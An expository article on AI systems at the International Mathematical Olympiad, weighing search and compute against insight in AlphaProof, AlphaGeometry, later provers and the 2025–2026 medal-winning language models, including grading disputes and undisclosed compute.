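The task is to find the largest number of different values that f(r) + f(−r) can take for any such function. The answer is 2. A proof needs an example that reaches two values, such as f(x) = 2⌈x⌉ − x, where ⌈x⌉ is x rounded up to a whole number. For this function, f(r) + f(−r) is 0 when r is a whole number and 2 otherwise. The proof also needs an argument that no such function reaches three values. For that part, AlphaProof applied the equations over and over, working through a long series of cases. Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities* describes the solution as very brute-force and all the AI systems of the time as lacking creativity.

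Gowers was more impressed, as his remark about a "non-obvious construction" shows. The two judgments are compatible because a proof can contain a surprising construction and still depend on laborious casework. Gowers qualified his praise because the system had taken much longer than the contestants and people had translated the problems for it, although he thought the program had done the essential mathematics itself.

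In the Lean users' discussion, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard similarly said that the students would no doubt have solved far more problems if they had also been given three days. Elapsed time also understates the amount of computing, since many chips can run at once. For example, using 500 TPU-days within three days takes about 167 chips.

The translation into Lean may have mattered most in combinatorics. A Lean expert on the project noted that even people find combinatorics problems and their solutions hard to formalize. AlphaProof's failures there may therefore partly reflect how awkward the problems are to express in Lean, as well as the ingenuity they demand.

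### What later provers disclosed

AlphaProof's developers released neither its training data nor code that others could run. Outsiders can therefore check its proofs but can't repeat its searches or count the failures, so they rely on what the developers chose to report about both. The same is true of many later provers, and some disclose less.

Prover design has changed since 2024. According to Aarhus University, the strongest current systems are typically agents built on leading general-purpose language models. Such an agent can write a long stretch of proof, read Lean's error messages and revise the proof.

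*Seed-Prover* (2025) describes a system that ByteDance trained with a reward of 1 when Lean accepted a proof and 0 when it didn't. The developers left out problems that the model already proved more than a quarter of the time and added easier variants of problems that were too hard. They sometimes included failed attempts and Lean's error messages in the prompt so that the model would learn to use them.

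Seed-Prover 1.5 offers some evidence that skill can replace search. The first Seed-Prover solved 331 of 660 Putnam problems using 18 GPU-days on each. *Seed-Prover 1.5* (2025) reports that the new model solved 359 with a much smaller compute budget. The number solved also rose from 35 to 57 on Fate-H, another set of 100 problems, but only from 9 to 10 on the harder Fate-X. The new model needed less trial and error per problem after a long course of reinforcement learning, so part of the computation had moved into training. The new model's results also exclude the rest of the system. *Beyond the Library* (2026) puts the full Seed-Prover 1.5 system at an average of 10 GPU-days per problem, or about $169.

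Harmonic, another AI company, offers its prover Aristotle as an online service. *MathAdv* (2026) submitted each problem once and waited up to 30 minutes for a result, but the service didn't show how much compute Aristotle used. The paper counted each submission as a single attempt, though Aristotle may have done any amount of search to produce the result. For an older prover, InternLM2.5-Step-Prover, the paper reports that one run allowed 100 rounds of search with 32 proposed steps in each, so a single attempt could include 3,200 trials.

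AxiomProver, from the company Axiom Math, produced Lean proofs of all six problems from the 2026 Olympiad. Proofs that Lean accepts show that the solutions are correct, but they don't show how many attempts failed. *Numina-Lean-Agent* (2026), which compares an open system with AxiomProver and others on the 2025 Putnam, gives budgets for its own system. Its developers budgeted about $50 for most problems, but about $300 for one hard problem and $1,000 for another, and those two took up most of the total budget.

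AlphaProof became part of a larger system, AlphaProof Nexus, in which language-model agents can call on it for help with particular proofs. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (2026) reports that Nexus solved 9 of 353 open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, at a running cost of a few hundred dollars each. *h1* (2026), a study of a rival system, points out that published cost figures for Nexus exclude failed attempts and the cost of AlphaProof.

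Counting failed attempts can greatly increase the cost per success. For example, if Nexus had spent $300 on each of the 353 problems, its nine successes would have cost about $11,800 each.

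## Geometry: AlphaGeometry compared with random and rule-based constructions

AlphaProof's results include no comparison with a random guesser, but researchers have made one in geometry.

AlphaGeometry 2, which has its own formal language, was used for the 2024 geometry problem instead of AlphaProof. Hubert and colleagues explain that Lean's library lacked basic notions such as incircles, so many Olympiad geometry problems were impractical to state in Lean.

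### How the work is divided

*Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations* (Trinh, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes the first AlphaGeometry. One of its two parts is a symbolic engine, a program that starts from the facts in a problem and derives everything its fixed rules allow. Some rules are geometric. Others treat angles, ratios and distances as linear equations. For example, from a − b = b − c and d − c = a − d, the engine concludes that b = d, because a + c equals both 2b and 2d. The engine alternates between the two kinds of rule until neither adds anything new.

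If the goal still isn't among the derived facts, the engine is stuck, because it can't add anything to the diagram. A language model then proposes an auxiliary construction, usually a point that the problem doesn't mention, and the engine runs again. For example, suppose the task is to prove that the angles at B and C are equal in a triangle with AB = AC. Once the model adds D, the midpoint of BC, triangles ABD and ACD have three matching sides, so their angles match too. Choosing the construction is the part of a geometry proof that seems to need insight, because there are infinitely many possible points.

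Unlike Lean, which rejects AlphaProof's proofs if a step is missing, the engine fills in missing steps, so adding one good point to the diagram can be enough to complete a long proof. The model depends heavily on the engine. In *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2*, Chervonyi, Trinh and colleagues (2025) had their models write whole proofs without it. Most of the steps were valid, but the models couldn't produce complete proofs.

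### The added point in Problem 4

The 2024 problem starts with a triangle ABC and its incentre I, the centre of the circle that touches all three sides. X is the point on BC, other than C, for which the line through X parallel to AC touches this circle. Y is the point on BC, other than B, for which the line through Y parallel to AB touches the same circle. The line AI meets the circle through A, B and C again at P, and K and L are the midpoints of AC and AB. Contestants had to prove that the angles KIL and YPX add up to 180°.

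Midpoints and incentres are usually hard to use together, and Chervonyi and colleagues say a contestant would typically turn to trigonometry or complex numbers. AlphaGeometry 2 instead added a point E on line BI such that angle AEB is a right angle.

This makes L the midpoint of the hypotenuse of right triangle AEB, so L is equally far from A, B and E. Triangle ALE is therefore isosceles, and its angle at L equals angle ABC. Triangle IPC is also isosceles, with the same angle at P, so the two triangles are similar and AL/CP = AE/CI. Triangles AEI and CIX are similar too, since each has a right angle and an angle equal to half of angle ACB, so AE/CI = AI/CX.

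These equations give AL/CP = AI/CX. Angles LAI and PCX are both half of angle BAC, so triangles ALI and CPX are similar, and angle AIL equals angle CXP. A similar argument shows that angle AIK equals angle BYP, and adding up the angles finishes the proof. Everything after the choice of E is routine work with angles and ratios, which the engine is built to do. Google DeepMind reports that the system took 19 seconds once it had the problem in its formal language.

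### Training on random diagrams

The first AlphaGeometry learned to propose points without seeing any human proofs. Trinh and colleagues had a program draw random diagrams, and the engine derived every fact it could about each one. For each fact, the program then traced which parts of the diagram the proof had used. In one published example, the proof that line HA is perpendicular to BC uses two points, D and E, that aren't needed to draw either line. The model learns to supply such points because the program leaves them out of the problem and puts them in the solution, which is much easier than finding a construction.

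Generating AlphaGeometry's training data took 100,000 processors 72 hours. Removing duplicates left 100 million theorems with proofs, 9 million of which included an auxiliary construction. The total was 7.2 million processor-hours, or 48 minutes of processor time for each example with a construction. None of the 30 Olympiad problems used for testing appeared in the data. AlphaGeometry 2 trained on about 300 million theorems from diagrams up to twice as large, and half of its examples included constructions, compared with 9% for the original.

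The model's apparent feel for useful points thus came from a vast amount of automated trial and error, as AlphaProof's skill did.

### How many attempts AlphaGeometry 2 needs

Chervonyi and colleagues tested AlphaGeometry 2 on all the Olympiad's geometry questions from 2000 to 2024, which they split into 50 problems. The engine alone solves 16, and the full system solves 42, slightly more than the average gold medallist's 40.9. Six of the eight unsolved problems can't be expressed in the system's language, mostly because they involve inequalities or a variable number of points.

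The other 26 solved problems need a construction. When the model made only its single most probable proposal, the system solved 2 of them. With 32 varied proposals per problem and no tree search, it solved 9. The remaining 17 took the full search. The 2 solved with a single proposal come closest to insight as defined here, though the model had some help. Before proposing anything, it receives the facts the engine has derived, the facts that would follow if the goal were true, and further facts that a program finds by measuring the diagram.

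The full search uses beam search to build constructions point by point. At each level, it keeps the most promising partial constructions and tries several additions to each. The best single search keeps 128 partial constructions, tries 32 additions to each and goes four levels deep. Zhao, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Achieving Olympiad-Level Geometry Large Language Model Agent via Complexity Boosting Reinforcement Learning*, calculate that this takes 16,384 engine runs.

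AlphaGeometry 2 runs several such searches at once. Some are deep and narrow, others are shallow and wide, and some add several points at a time. When an attempt fails, the system saves any facts it proved about the original diagram for all the searches to use. AlphaGeometry 2 solved 42 problems this way and 38 with the first AlphaGeometry's setup.

This much searching is practical only with a fast engine. On 25 problems that the engine can't solve alone, the old version of the engine took an average of 1,180 seconds to derive everything it could. The new version takes 3.4 seconds, which is more than 300 times faster. Part of the gain comes from a better algorithm. To find similar triangles, for example, the new version gives each triangle a code for its shape and looks for repeated codes. At these speeds, 16,384 runs on one machine would take about 224 days with the old version and 16 hours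 with the new one.

Some results suggest that the model guesses well, even though it also searches a lot. The first AlphaGeometry solved 25 of 30 test problems when it kept 512 partial constructions, and 21 when it kept only 8. Without the model, its engine solved 14. The narrower search therefore kept most of the model's gain, 7 extra problems compared with 11. But even the narrow search allowed about 4,000 engine runs per problem, enough for a poor guesser to succeed fairly often.

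Later systems also rely on many attempts. ByteDance's *Seed-Prover* includes a geometry program that solved 43 of the 50 problems, and solved the 2025 contest's geometry problem in two seconds after people had translated it. The program did significantly worse when its model proposed all the added points at once than when it searched for them one at a time, apparently because the model couldn't reliably produce a whole construction in one step.

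Zhao and colleagues built a language-model agent that solved 44 of the 50 problems after training on only 13,000 geometry examples, although the general model it started from had already been trained extensively. For each problem, the agent was allowed 256 attempts of up to 200 steps each, or at most 51,200 steps. It could also propose intermediate claims for the engine to test, and without this ability it solved 35. The agent needed far less geometry training than AlphaGeometry 2, but it took so many steps on each problem that its results show little sign of insight in the strict sense.

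### Replacing the model with random points

Trinh and colleagues compared their model with hand-written rules. One rule applies when segments OA and OB are equal and perpendicular, and extends AO past O to a point C with OC = OA. With 18 such rules and 250 parallel processors for 1.5 hours, the engine solved 18 of the 30 problems, compared with 25 with the trained model. The difference of seven may reflect the value of learned intuition, but it also depends on how good the rules are.

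Duan, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions*, wrote better rules for choosing constructions. Their program, HAGeo, uses no neural network. It calculates coordinates for everything in the diagram and looks for coincidences. The candidates for new points include any point where three lines happen to meet, and any midpoint, reflection or foot of a perpendicular that happens to lie on another line. HAGeo picks at random among these candidates, sometimes adds a completely random construction, and repeats this for six rounds before running the engine.

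Duan and colleagues' engine solved 15 of the 30 problems on its own, 25 with purely random points, and 28 with the rules and up to 4,096 attempts per problem. They credit AlphaGeometry with 24 instead of the published 25 because, they say, its solution to the first problem of 2020 assumes without proof that three points lie on a line. If they are right, AlphaGeometry's engine accepted an invalid proof.

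Adding random points was enough to solve 10 of the 15 problems that the engine couldn't solve alone. So a program that can test thousands of constructions doesn't always need insight to find one that works.

A short rule could have suggested the point E in Problem 4 of the 2024 IMO. E is the foot of the perpendicular from A to BI, and it also lies on the line through the midpoints K and L. HAGeo has a rule for finding this kind of coincidence, and Duan and colleagues illustrate the rule with the same configuration under different letters. HAGeo solved the problem within 20 seconds, but Duan and colleagues don't say which points it added.

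The results for random points and AlphaGeometry aren't directly comparable because the engines differ. Duan and colleagues' engine ran about 24 times faster than AlphaGeometry's on the same machine. It can also prove that two differently named points coincide, a common trick in hard proofs that the first AlphaGeometry couldn't use. *Euclid-Omni* (Li, Bi and colleagues, 2026) provides another comparison with a single engine, Euclidea. Euclidea solved 16 problems alone, 17 with points suggested by either GPT-4o or Gemini 2.5 Flash, which are general-purpose models, and 22 with a model trained on 100,000 geometry examples. The table groups the results by engine.

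| Engine | Origin of the added points | Solved out of 30 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGeometry | None | 14 | Trinh and colleagues |
| AlphaGeometry | GPT-4 | 15 | Trinh and colleagues |
| AlphaGeometry | Older hand-written rules | 18 | Trinh and colleagues |
| AlphaGeometry | Its trained model | 25 | Trinh and colleagues |
| HAGeo | None | 15 | Duan and colleagues |
| HAGeo | Random choice | 25 | Duan and colleagues |
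| HAGeo | New hand-written rules | 28 | Duan and colleagues |
| Euclidea | None | 16 | Li and colleagues |
| Euclidea | General-purpose models | 17 | Li and colleagues |
| Euclidea | Model trained on geometry | 22 | Li and colleagues |
| AlphaGeometry 2 | None | 15 | Chervonyi and colleagues |
| AlphaGeometry 2 | Its trained models | 30 | Chervonyi and colleagues |

Results are easier to compare when they come from the same engine. In Li and colleagues' tests, training on geometry clearly helped, but their trained model solved fewer problems than Duan and colleagues' engine did with random points. AlphaGeometry 2 solves all 30 problems, so random choice has matched only the first AlphaGeometry.

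### Harder problems

The 30 problems are also fairly easy by Olympiad standards. Users of a Chinese mathematics platform rated their difficulty at 2.85 on average, on a scale from 1 to 7. Duan and colleagues assembled 409 problems with an average difficulty of 3.47 and tested three methods on them. The numbers in the column headings are attempts per problem.

| Difficulty | Problems | AlphaGeometry, reduced search | Random, 2,048 | Rules, 2,048 | Random, 8,192 | Rules, 8,192 |
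|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 161 | 118 | 127 | 141 | 128 | 149 |
| 3 to 4 | 112 | 44 | 62 | 87 | 69 | 93 |
| 4 to 5 | 71 | 13 | 13 | 29 | 18 | 36 |
| 5 to 6 | 43 | 2 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 7 |
| 6 to 7 | 22 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| All | 409 | 177 | 204 | 263 | 218 | 287 |

The random and rule-based methods use the same engine and the same number of attempts, so the difference between their results comes from how they choose points. With 2,048 attempts, the rule-based method solved 59 more problems than the random one. Giving the random method four times as many attempts raised its own total by only 14. The rule-based method had a small advantage on the easiest problems, but it solved more than twice as many as the random method among those rated between 4 and 5. Choosing points well can therefore save many attempts on harder problems. But even with 8,192 attempts per problem, the rule-based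 method solved only 9 of the 65 problems rated 5 or above.

AlphaGeometry's low score of 177 is harder to interpret because it reflects a slow engine as well as the model's guesses. Duan and colleagues ran AlphaGeometry on one machine with 64 processor cores and a single graphics chip, with 1.5 hours for the model's proposals and another 1.5 for the engine. To fit these limits, they kept 16 partial constructions instead of 512 and searched 8 levels deep instead of 16. That allows about 8,000 engine runs, compared with about 262,000 in the original search. The limits suited HAGeo better because its engine is much faster. The comparison didn't include AlphaGeometry 2.

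### Solving problems without added points

Some geometry programs avoid constructions by turning the problem into algebra. To prove that the diagonals of a parallelogram cut each other in half, for example, one can place its corners at (0, 0), (b, 0), (b + d, e) and (d, e). The midpoint of each diagonal is ((b + d)/2, e/2), so the midpoints coincide. Wu's method, which Wu Wen-Tsün published in the 1970s, does this for much harder problems. It writes the given facts and the goal as polynomial equations, then uses a fixed procedure to decide whether the goal follows from the facts.

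Trinh and colleagues reported that Wu's method solved 10 of the 30 problems. Sinha, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *Wu's Method can Boost Symbolic AI to Rival Silver Medalists*, solved 15 with it, though they could translate only 26 of the problems for their software. On a laptop, 14 of the 15 took less than five seconds each. Wu's method and AlphaGeometry's engine together solved 21, close to the average silver medallist's 22.9, without a language model or any guessing. Wu's method also solved two of the five problems that AlphaGeometry had missed, so Wu's method and AlphaGeometry together solved 27.

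A person would probably need a lot of insight to solve 21 of these problems, but a program can solve that many with fixed procedures. How hard a geometry problem is for people is therefore a poor guide to how much insight a program needs to solve it.

### Claims of superhuman creativity

Chervonyi and colleagues report that their geometry experts and Olympiad medallists see "superhuman creativity" in many of AlphaGeometry 2's solutions. Problem 4 is one of their examples. A more striking one comes from the shortlist for the 2009 contest. The task is to prove that a triangle ABC with incentre I is equilateral if the incentres of the triangles BIC, CIA and AIB form an equilateral triangle. The only solutions Chervonyi and colleagues knew used heavy calculation or a proof by contradiction with inequalities. AlphaGeometry 2 found one that used neither by adding 13 points, most of them centres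 of circles that don't appear in the problem.

The proof is original, and few people would have thought of those points, but its originality is weak evidence of how the system found it. A person may need several minutes to explore an added point, so people try points that look natural, while an engine that takes a few seconds per run can also try strange ones. A large search without human habits should turn up unfamiliar proofs even if most of its guesses are poor. As with AlphaProof, the published proof leaves out the failed attempts. After finding a proof, the first AlphaGeometry also removed any added points that the proof didn't need, which makes the choice of points look more deliberate than it was.

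AlphaGeometry 2 solved 20 of 30 especially hard problems from past years' lists, so it still has limits.

### Why geometry may be a special case

Without its language model, AlphaGeometry 2 solves 16 problems instead of 42, so the other 26 need added points. This doesn't show that a trained model has to choose them. On easier problems, random choice can work if the engine is fast enough. The choice matters much more on harder problems, but Duan and colleagues got a large improvement there from a handful of human-written rules. The insight in those rules is human knowledge of geometry, and the program still needs many attempts to use it.

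Chervonyi and colleagues don't report how many problems AlphaGeometry 2's engine would solve with random points, so how much its model improves on chance is unknown. The increase from 2 solved problems to 9 with 32 proposals suggests that the model is often close to a useful point. A fair test would run the same engine with 32 random proposals.

The successful methods also need surprisingly little foresight about the proof. ByteDance trained its model to add points without giving it the problem's goal, and none of HAGeo's listed rules refers to the goal. A point that lets the engine prove more facts about the diagram is often good enough, because the engine will find the path to the goal. In most other fields, a promising idea still leaves a lot of work to do.

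Geometry has other advantages. A program can measure a diagram to check whether a claim appears true before anyone proves it. Trinh and colleagues note that algebraic methods can decide all 30 of their test problems, given enough time and memory. Siddharth Bhat, one of Sinha's co-authors, compares Olympiad geometry to a chess endgame, "fixed with little wiggle room".

Trinh and colleagues list four things their approach would need in another subject: a formal version of its objects, a way to generate random starting facts, an engine that derives their consequences, and a way to trace which facts each proof used. They expected the first two to be difficult in combinatorics, where formal methods were still at an early stage. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) likewise says that the early Olympiad systems depended heavily on reliable symbolic checking to produce training data and to search.

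## The 2025 gold medals in ordinary language, and the perfect scores of 2026

AlphaProof and the geometry programs relied on symbolic software to check their guesses. In July 2025, language models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached gold-medal level without it. Each wrote its proofs in ordinary language and scored 35 of 42 points, the minimum for a gold medal.

Luong and Lockhart (2025) report in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* that in 2024, experts had to translate the problems for Google DeepMind's systems, and the computation took two to three days. In 2025, a version of Gemini Deep Think, a mode in which the Gemini model reasons at length before answering, worked from the official problem statements within the contest's limit of 4.5 hours per session. OpenAI's experimental model had the same time limit, and neither system used Lean,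 the internet or any other tool.

Both models solved the first five problems and missed the sixth. Scientific American's *Can Writing Math Proofs Teach AI to Reason Like Humans?* (2025) reports that only 26 of the 630 contestants did better. Another 46 matched the models' score of 35, the most common score that year. This suggests that the first five problems were within reach of a strong contestant and the sixth was much harder.

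Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* makes a similar point, using difficulty ratings to argue that the medals confirmed an ability the models had already shown. The solved problems were rated 5 to 25 on MOHS, a difficulty scale for olympiad problems, and Deep Think had already solved a problem rated 30 from the United States olympiad.

### Who marked the proofs

Google DeepMind submitted its proofs to IMO coordinators, the mathematicians who mark the students' work. IMO president Gregor Dolinar confirmed the score and said the graders found the solutions clear and mostly easy to follow. But Luong and Lockhart say the IMO checked only the answers, not the system or the process that produced them.

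OpenAI arranged its own marking. According to *OpenAI jumps gun on International Math Olympiad gold medal announcement*, three former IMO medallists graded each proof blind and had to agree. In *Gemini Deep Think learns math, wins gold medal at International Math Olympiad*, Thang Luong of Google DeepMind pointed out that a company that skipped the official process might have lost a point without knowing it, and that 34 points would have earned silver instead of gold.

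Some people at the contest also questioned how official the marking of the AI entries was. In *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator*, a coordinator recalls company representatives carrying laptops around the closing party and asking coordinators to assess proofs on the spot. Students' marks come from a slower process that involves confidential marking schemes and discussions among coordinators and team leaders. The coordinator also says that no formal rules governed the AI entries. *IMO 2025* (2025), a blog post about the contest, calls claims of official grading "misrepresentations at best" and argues that someone outside the companies should set and publish the test conditions.

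The Express Tribune, however, reports that IMO judges certified the results of the companies that cooperated, including Google. Both accounts could be true if coordinators confirmed the proofs without following the full procedure used for students.

Both companies published their proofs, so readers can check them whatever the outcome of the dispute. One reader with competition experience went through both companies' solutions to Problems 1, 4 and 5 and expected all of them to earn full marks. It is much harder to check how the models arrived at these proofs.

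### What the companies disclosed

| | Google DeepMind | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Training method | Reinforcement learning with data on multi-step reasoning, problem-solving and theorem-proving | General-purpose reinforcement learning for answers that are hard to verify |
| Method during the contest | Several lines of thought in parallel, which the model could combine | Hours of reasoning |
| Help specific to the contest | A collection of worked solutions, and general hints on Olympiad problems | None, according to OpenAI |
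| Training compute | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| Number of attempts or parallel lines | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| How the system chose the final proof | Not disclosed in detail | Not disclosed |

Google's hints could matter a lot, because a good hint can supply the step that seems to need insight. For example, outside researchers got the ordinary Gemini 2.5 Pro to solve the first five problems, but their prompts suggested induction for Problem 1 and analytic geometry for Problem 2. Google described its own hints as general advice on approaching Olympiad problems.

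The Decoder's *Google DeepMind's Gemini wins Mathematical Olympiad gold using only natural language* cites Vinay Ramasesh of Google DeepMind as saying that a Deep Think system that wasn't given the contest material or instructions got the same score. If so, the model didn't need them to win gold. They may still have reduced the amount of search, since two systems can reach the same score with very different numbers of attempts.

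The Decoder also reports that the standard Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 31.5%, or about 13 points, which is about 22 fewer than the medal-winning version. Google hasn't published results that separate the effect of the new training from that of the longer reasoning and parallel lines of thought.

OpenAI presented its model as general-purpose. Noam Brown, a member of the team, contrasted Olympiad proofs with the answers to an easier American contest, which are whole numbers from 0 to 999. A program can mark those answers instantly, while experts may need hours to mark a long proof. Brown said the team had developed new techniques for tasks whose results are hard to check, and had also collected and trained on high-quality mathematical data.

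The team must have had some way to grade such proofs. In the Scientific American interview, Sheryl Hsu listed "being able to grade outputs that aren't single answers" among the biggest contributors. OpenAI hasn't explained how this grading worked or how many proofs it covered. The model may have learned from an enormous number of graded attempts, as AlphaProof did, but without Lean to grade them.

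Hsu also credited the extra test-time compute. Extending the model's thinking time from minutes to hours brought surprising gains on an internal test that Alexander Wei graded. These gains could have come from more search, better use of the same ideas, or both.

### Terence Tao's caution

In June 2025, the Fields Medal-winning mathematician Terence Tao doubted that a language model could solve Olympiad problems in real time. After the results, he warned against comparing AI scores with each other or with students' scores unless the test conditions were known.

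Tao asked readers to imagine a team of six students whose leader changes the rules. The leader might give them several days, rewrite the problems in a more convenient form, or allow computers and textbooks. All six students might work on the same problem and tell each other which approaches failed, while the leader steers them towards promising ones. The leader might submit only the best of their solutions, or quietly withdraw the team if none was good enough. Students who might not always reach bronze under the normal rules could reliably win gold with some of these changes.

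Tao said the warning wasn't about any single result, and declined to comment on self-reported scores from companies that hadn't disclosed their methods in advance.

OpenAI said its model worked under standard conditions, with "4.5 hours, no internet, no calculators", and wasn't built for mathematics. Google also stressed the time limit and the official problem statements. These assurances rule out several of the changes on Tao's list, such as extra days, outside tools and a translation into Lean, but they don't cover how much work the models did in parallel or how a final proof was selected.

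Even finishing within the time limit doesn't show that a system did less trial and error than one that took days, because it could have run on more chips at once. A large computing cluster is similar to the machine in Tao's comparison that lets students experience months of thinking in 4.5 hours. With 1,000 chips, a 4.5-hour session would provide about 188 chip-days, or 62 for each of its three problems. AlphaProof's second-largest test budget was 50 TPU-days per problem, though the chips may differ, and neither company has said how many it used.

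Choosing among several attempts can change a score even more. Suppose a model finds a correct proof in 30% of its attempts on each of five problems. With one attempt per problem, it has about a 0.2% chance of solving all five. With 20 attempts per problem and a judge that always recognises a correct proof, the chance is 99.6%. If the judge chooses at random, the chance is still about 0.2%.

A score of 35 without Lean is therefore evidence of good proposals, good judgement of proofs, or both. In machine learning research, good judgement would save experiments only if it could reject bad ideas before anyone tested them. Judging a finished proof is easier, because the proof contains everything needed to decide whether it is right.

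Tao's last example, the team that quietly withdraws, applies to the whole field. A company whose model does badly can choose not to announce the result, so the published scores may make AI systems look more reliable than they are.

### How creative the proofs were

Willison quotes the OpenAI researcher Sébastien Bubeck, who saw "genuinely creative proofs" in the company's result. Problem 1 shows how hard it is to judge creativity from a finished solution.

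The problem concerns a triangle of points (a, b) with n points on each side, where a and b are positive whole numbers and a + b is at most n + 1. Contestants had to cover all the points with n different lines and find how many of the lines could be "sunny", meaning not parallel to any side of the triangle. For every n from 3 upwards, the possible numbers are 0, 1 and 3.

The usual solution starts with the 3n − 3 points on the edge of the triangle. A line that doesn't run along a side can pass through at most two of them, so n such lines cover at most 2n. This isn't enough when n is greater than 3, so at least one line must run along a side. Removing that line leaves a smaller triangle with one fewer line and the same number of sunny lines. Repeating this step leaves a triangle of six points to be covered by three lines, where checking a few cases rules out exactly two sunny lines.

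OpenAI's model took the approach that the reader with competition experience would expect most people to take. Google's model proved a more general result, which ruled out two sunny lines without the messy cases. The reader found this neater but less intuitive, and wondered whether Google's training had included a nearly identical problem. If it hadn't, the proof was more impressive. Without seeing the training data or any abandoned attempts, outsiders can't tell whether the model saw this idea directly, remembered something similar, or found it after many failures.

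Epoch AI later tested the public version of Deep Think, in work that Google commissioned. *Evaluating Gemini 2.5 Deep Think's math capabilities* reports better use of background knowledge and more precise calculation, but limited creativity. This fits a model that solves fairly hard problems by applying known methods well. The public version differed from the contest version, so the findings apply only indirectly to the gold medal.

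### Problem 6

The problem that both models missed was to find the smallest number of rectangular tiles that can be placed on a grid of 2,025 by 2,025 squares so that every row and every column has exactly one uncovered square. The tiles may have different sizes but can't overlap.

The smallest possible number of tiles is 2,112. Leaving the diagonal uncovered is a natural first idea, but it takes almost twice as many. The squares on each side of the diagonal form a staircase that takes 2,024 tiles to cover, which makes 4,048 in total.

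A 4 by 4 grid shows how to do better. Covering everything except the diagonal takes six tiles, but the arrangement below uses only five. Each letter marks a tile, and the dots are uncovered squares.

```
A . B B
A C C .
. C C D
E E . D
```

The full construction uses the same idea and the fact that 2,025 is 45 × 45. It has 44 × 44 = 1,936 large tiles, each measuring 45 × 45 squares. Each tile is shifted by one square relative to its neighbours, so the pattern is slightly tilted and leaves single uncovered squares between the tiles. Another 176 tiles fill the spaces along the edges, for a total of 2,112.

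A proof must also show that no arrangement uses fewer tiles. One way is to list the row of each uncovered square, column by column from left to right, which gives 2,025 different numbers. Let a be the length of the longest increasing sequence that can be picked out of the list in order, and b the length of the longest decreasing one. A theorem by Paul Erdős and George Szekeres implies that a × b is at least 2,025, so a + b is at least 90. The rest of the proof shows that any arrangement needs at least 2,025 + a + b − 3 tiles, which is never less than 2,112. For the diagonal, a is 2,025 and b is 1, which gives 4,048 again.

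OpenAI's model gave no answer to Problem 6. Wei said the model "knew" that it didn't have a correct solution, and he saw this as progress against language models' tendency to make things up. Luong and Lockhart don't say what, if anything, Google's model wrote for the problem. The IMO confirmed that Google's submitted answers were complete and correct, which suggests that the company submitted only the five solutions.

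Withholding a wrong proof is valuable when no formal checker exists, because the proof might otherwise be accepted as correct. But one problem is weak evidence of how reliably a model can do this. Even a judge that accepts half of all wrong proofs has an even chance of rejecting any particular one.

The best arrangement in Problem 6 is hard to imagine and far better than the obvious one, which makes the problem look like a good test of insight. At least five students solved it, since five had perfect scores. But a solver can experiment with small cases instead of imagining the whole construction at once. A 4 by 4 grid has only 24 ways to place the uncovered squares, and trying them by hand or with a short program would show that the obvious choice, the diagonal, isn't always best. The models may have failed partly because they didn't experiment enough with small cases, and they had no software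 to do it for them.

Failing one problem therefore doesn't establish a lasting limit on language models' insight. Without knowing the number of attempts, nobody outside the companies can tell whether the models were close. A later model's success on the same problem would also be hard to interpret, because the answer has been public since July 2025 and may be in its training data, so the next year's contest was a better test.

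### The perfect scores of 2026

The 2026 contest took place in Shanghai, and only seven of the 666 contestants earned full marks. Two Chinese companies, Xiaohongshu (RedNote) and Huawei, announced that their systems had also earned full marks. The Standard reports that technology companies received the problems only after the students had taken the exam and had to submit solutions within a set time.

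Xiaohongshu said that the rules prohibited human intervention during the test and that the IMO's organisers graded its solutions. Huawei said its system, Celia, had shown comprehensive problem-solving ability across several areas of mathematics, but the news report doesn't identify who graded its proofs. Xiaohongshu's score therefore has clearer outside support.

Chen describes Xiaohongshu's dots-note-3.0 as the lightest model in its family, but it didn't earn its perfect score alone. *Dots studio releases dots3-note Preview* (van Weelie, 2026) explains that the company built special software around a branch of the model. This software ran a generate-verify-refine loop, in which it generated proofs recursively, then used tools to evaluate them and revise them using the criticism. The score therefore isn't clear evidence that skill had replaced search.

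The version that Xiaohongshu released in August has 280 billion parameters but uses only 16 billion of them at a time. If the contest branch was similar, each attempt would have taken relatively little compute, so the loop could have run many of them, and the total search could have been large even with a small model. The company had promised a full technical report within a week of the release, but van Weelie notes that it hadn't published one by 17 August.

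Google DeepMind had planned to return in 2026 to try for a perfect score, but neither it nor OpenAI had announced a result when news of the two Chinese scores came out in late July. Deedy Das, a partner at the investment firm Menlo Ventures, tested four other systems on the 2026 problems: a model from OpenAI, one from Anthropic, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, and a system from Axiom Math, whose AxiomProver produced the Lean proofs mentioned earlier. Das said all four scored 42. The Standard's account of this informal test omits who marked the answers and how many attempts each system had.

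These results suggest that the 2025 systems missed the hardest problem more because of their own limitations than because of a permanent barrier. They don't show that newer models need fewer attempts to find a surprising construction. The 2026 problems were different, and Xiaohongshu's software could use tools that the 2025 systems didn't have. Better proposals, better judgement and more rounds of revision could each have contributed to the improvement.

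A perfect score also leaves no room to measure further progress on the same contest. If one system finds all six proofs in a few attempts and another needs thousands, both score 42. To compare them, an organiser could give both the same limit on total computation and record every attempt, including discarded ones. Still scoring 42 as the limit fell would be much better evidence of insight than a perfect score achieved with an undisclosed amount of computation.

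## Attempts, tokens and errors in systems that published their budgets

The chipmaker Nvidia also entered an AI system in the 2026 Olympiad. Official graders gave it 30 points, one more than it needed for a gold medal but well short of a perfect score. Unlike the 2025 medal winners, Nvidia published its models, training data and code. Its paper, *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*, also lists how much computing each problem took.

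### How Nvidia's system works

The system uses three versions of Nemotron 3 Ultra, a language model with 550 billion parameters. The general version is the one Nvidia had already released. The example-trained version learned from 414,890 worked examples produced by another company's model, about 70% of which show how to judge a proof rather than how to write one. The RL version was trained by reinforcement learning on 9,597 problems that the general version solved at least once, but not every time, in four attempts. During the contest, none of the three versions could use Lean, other software or the internet.

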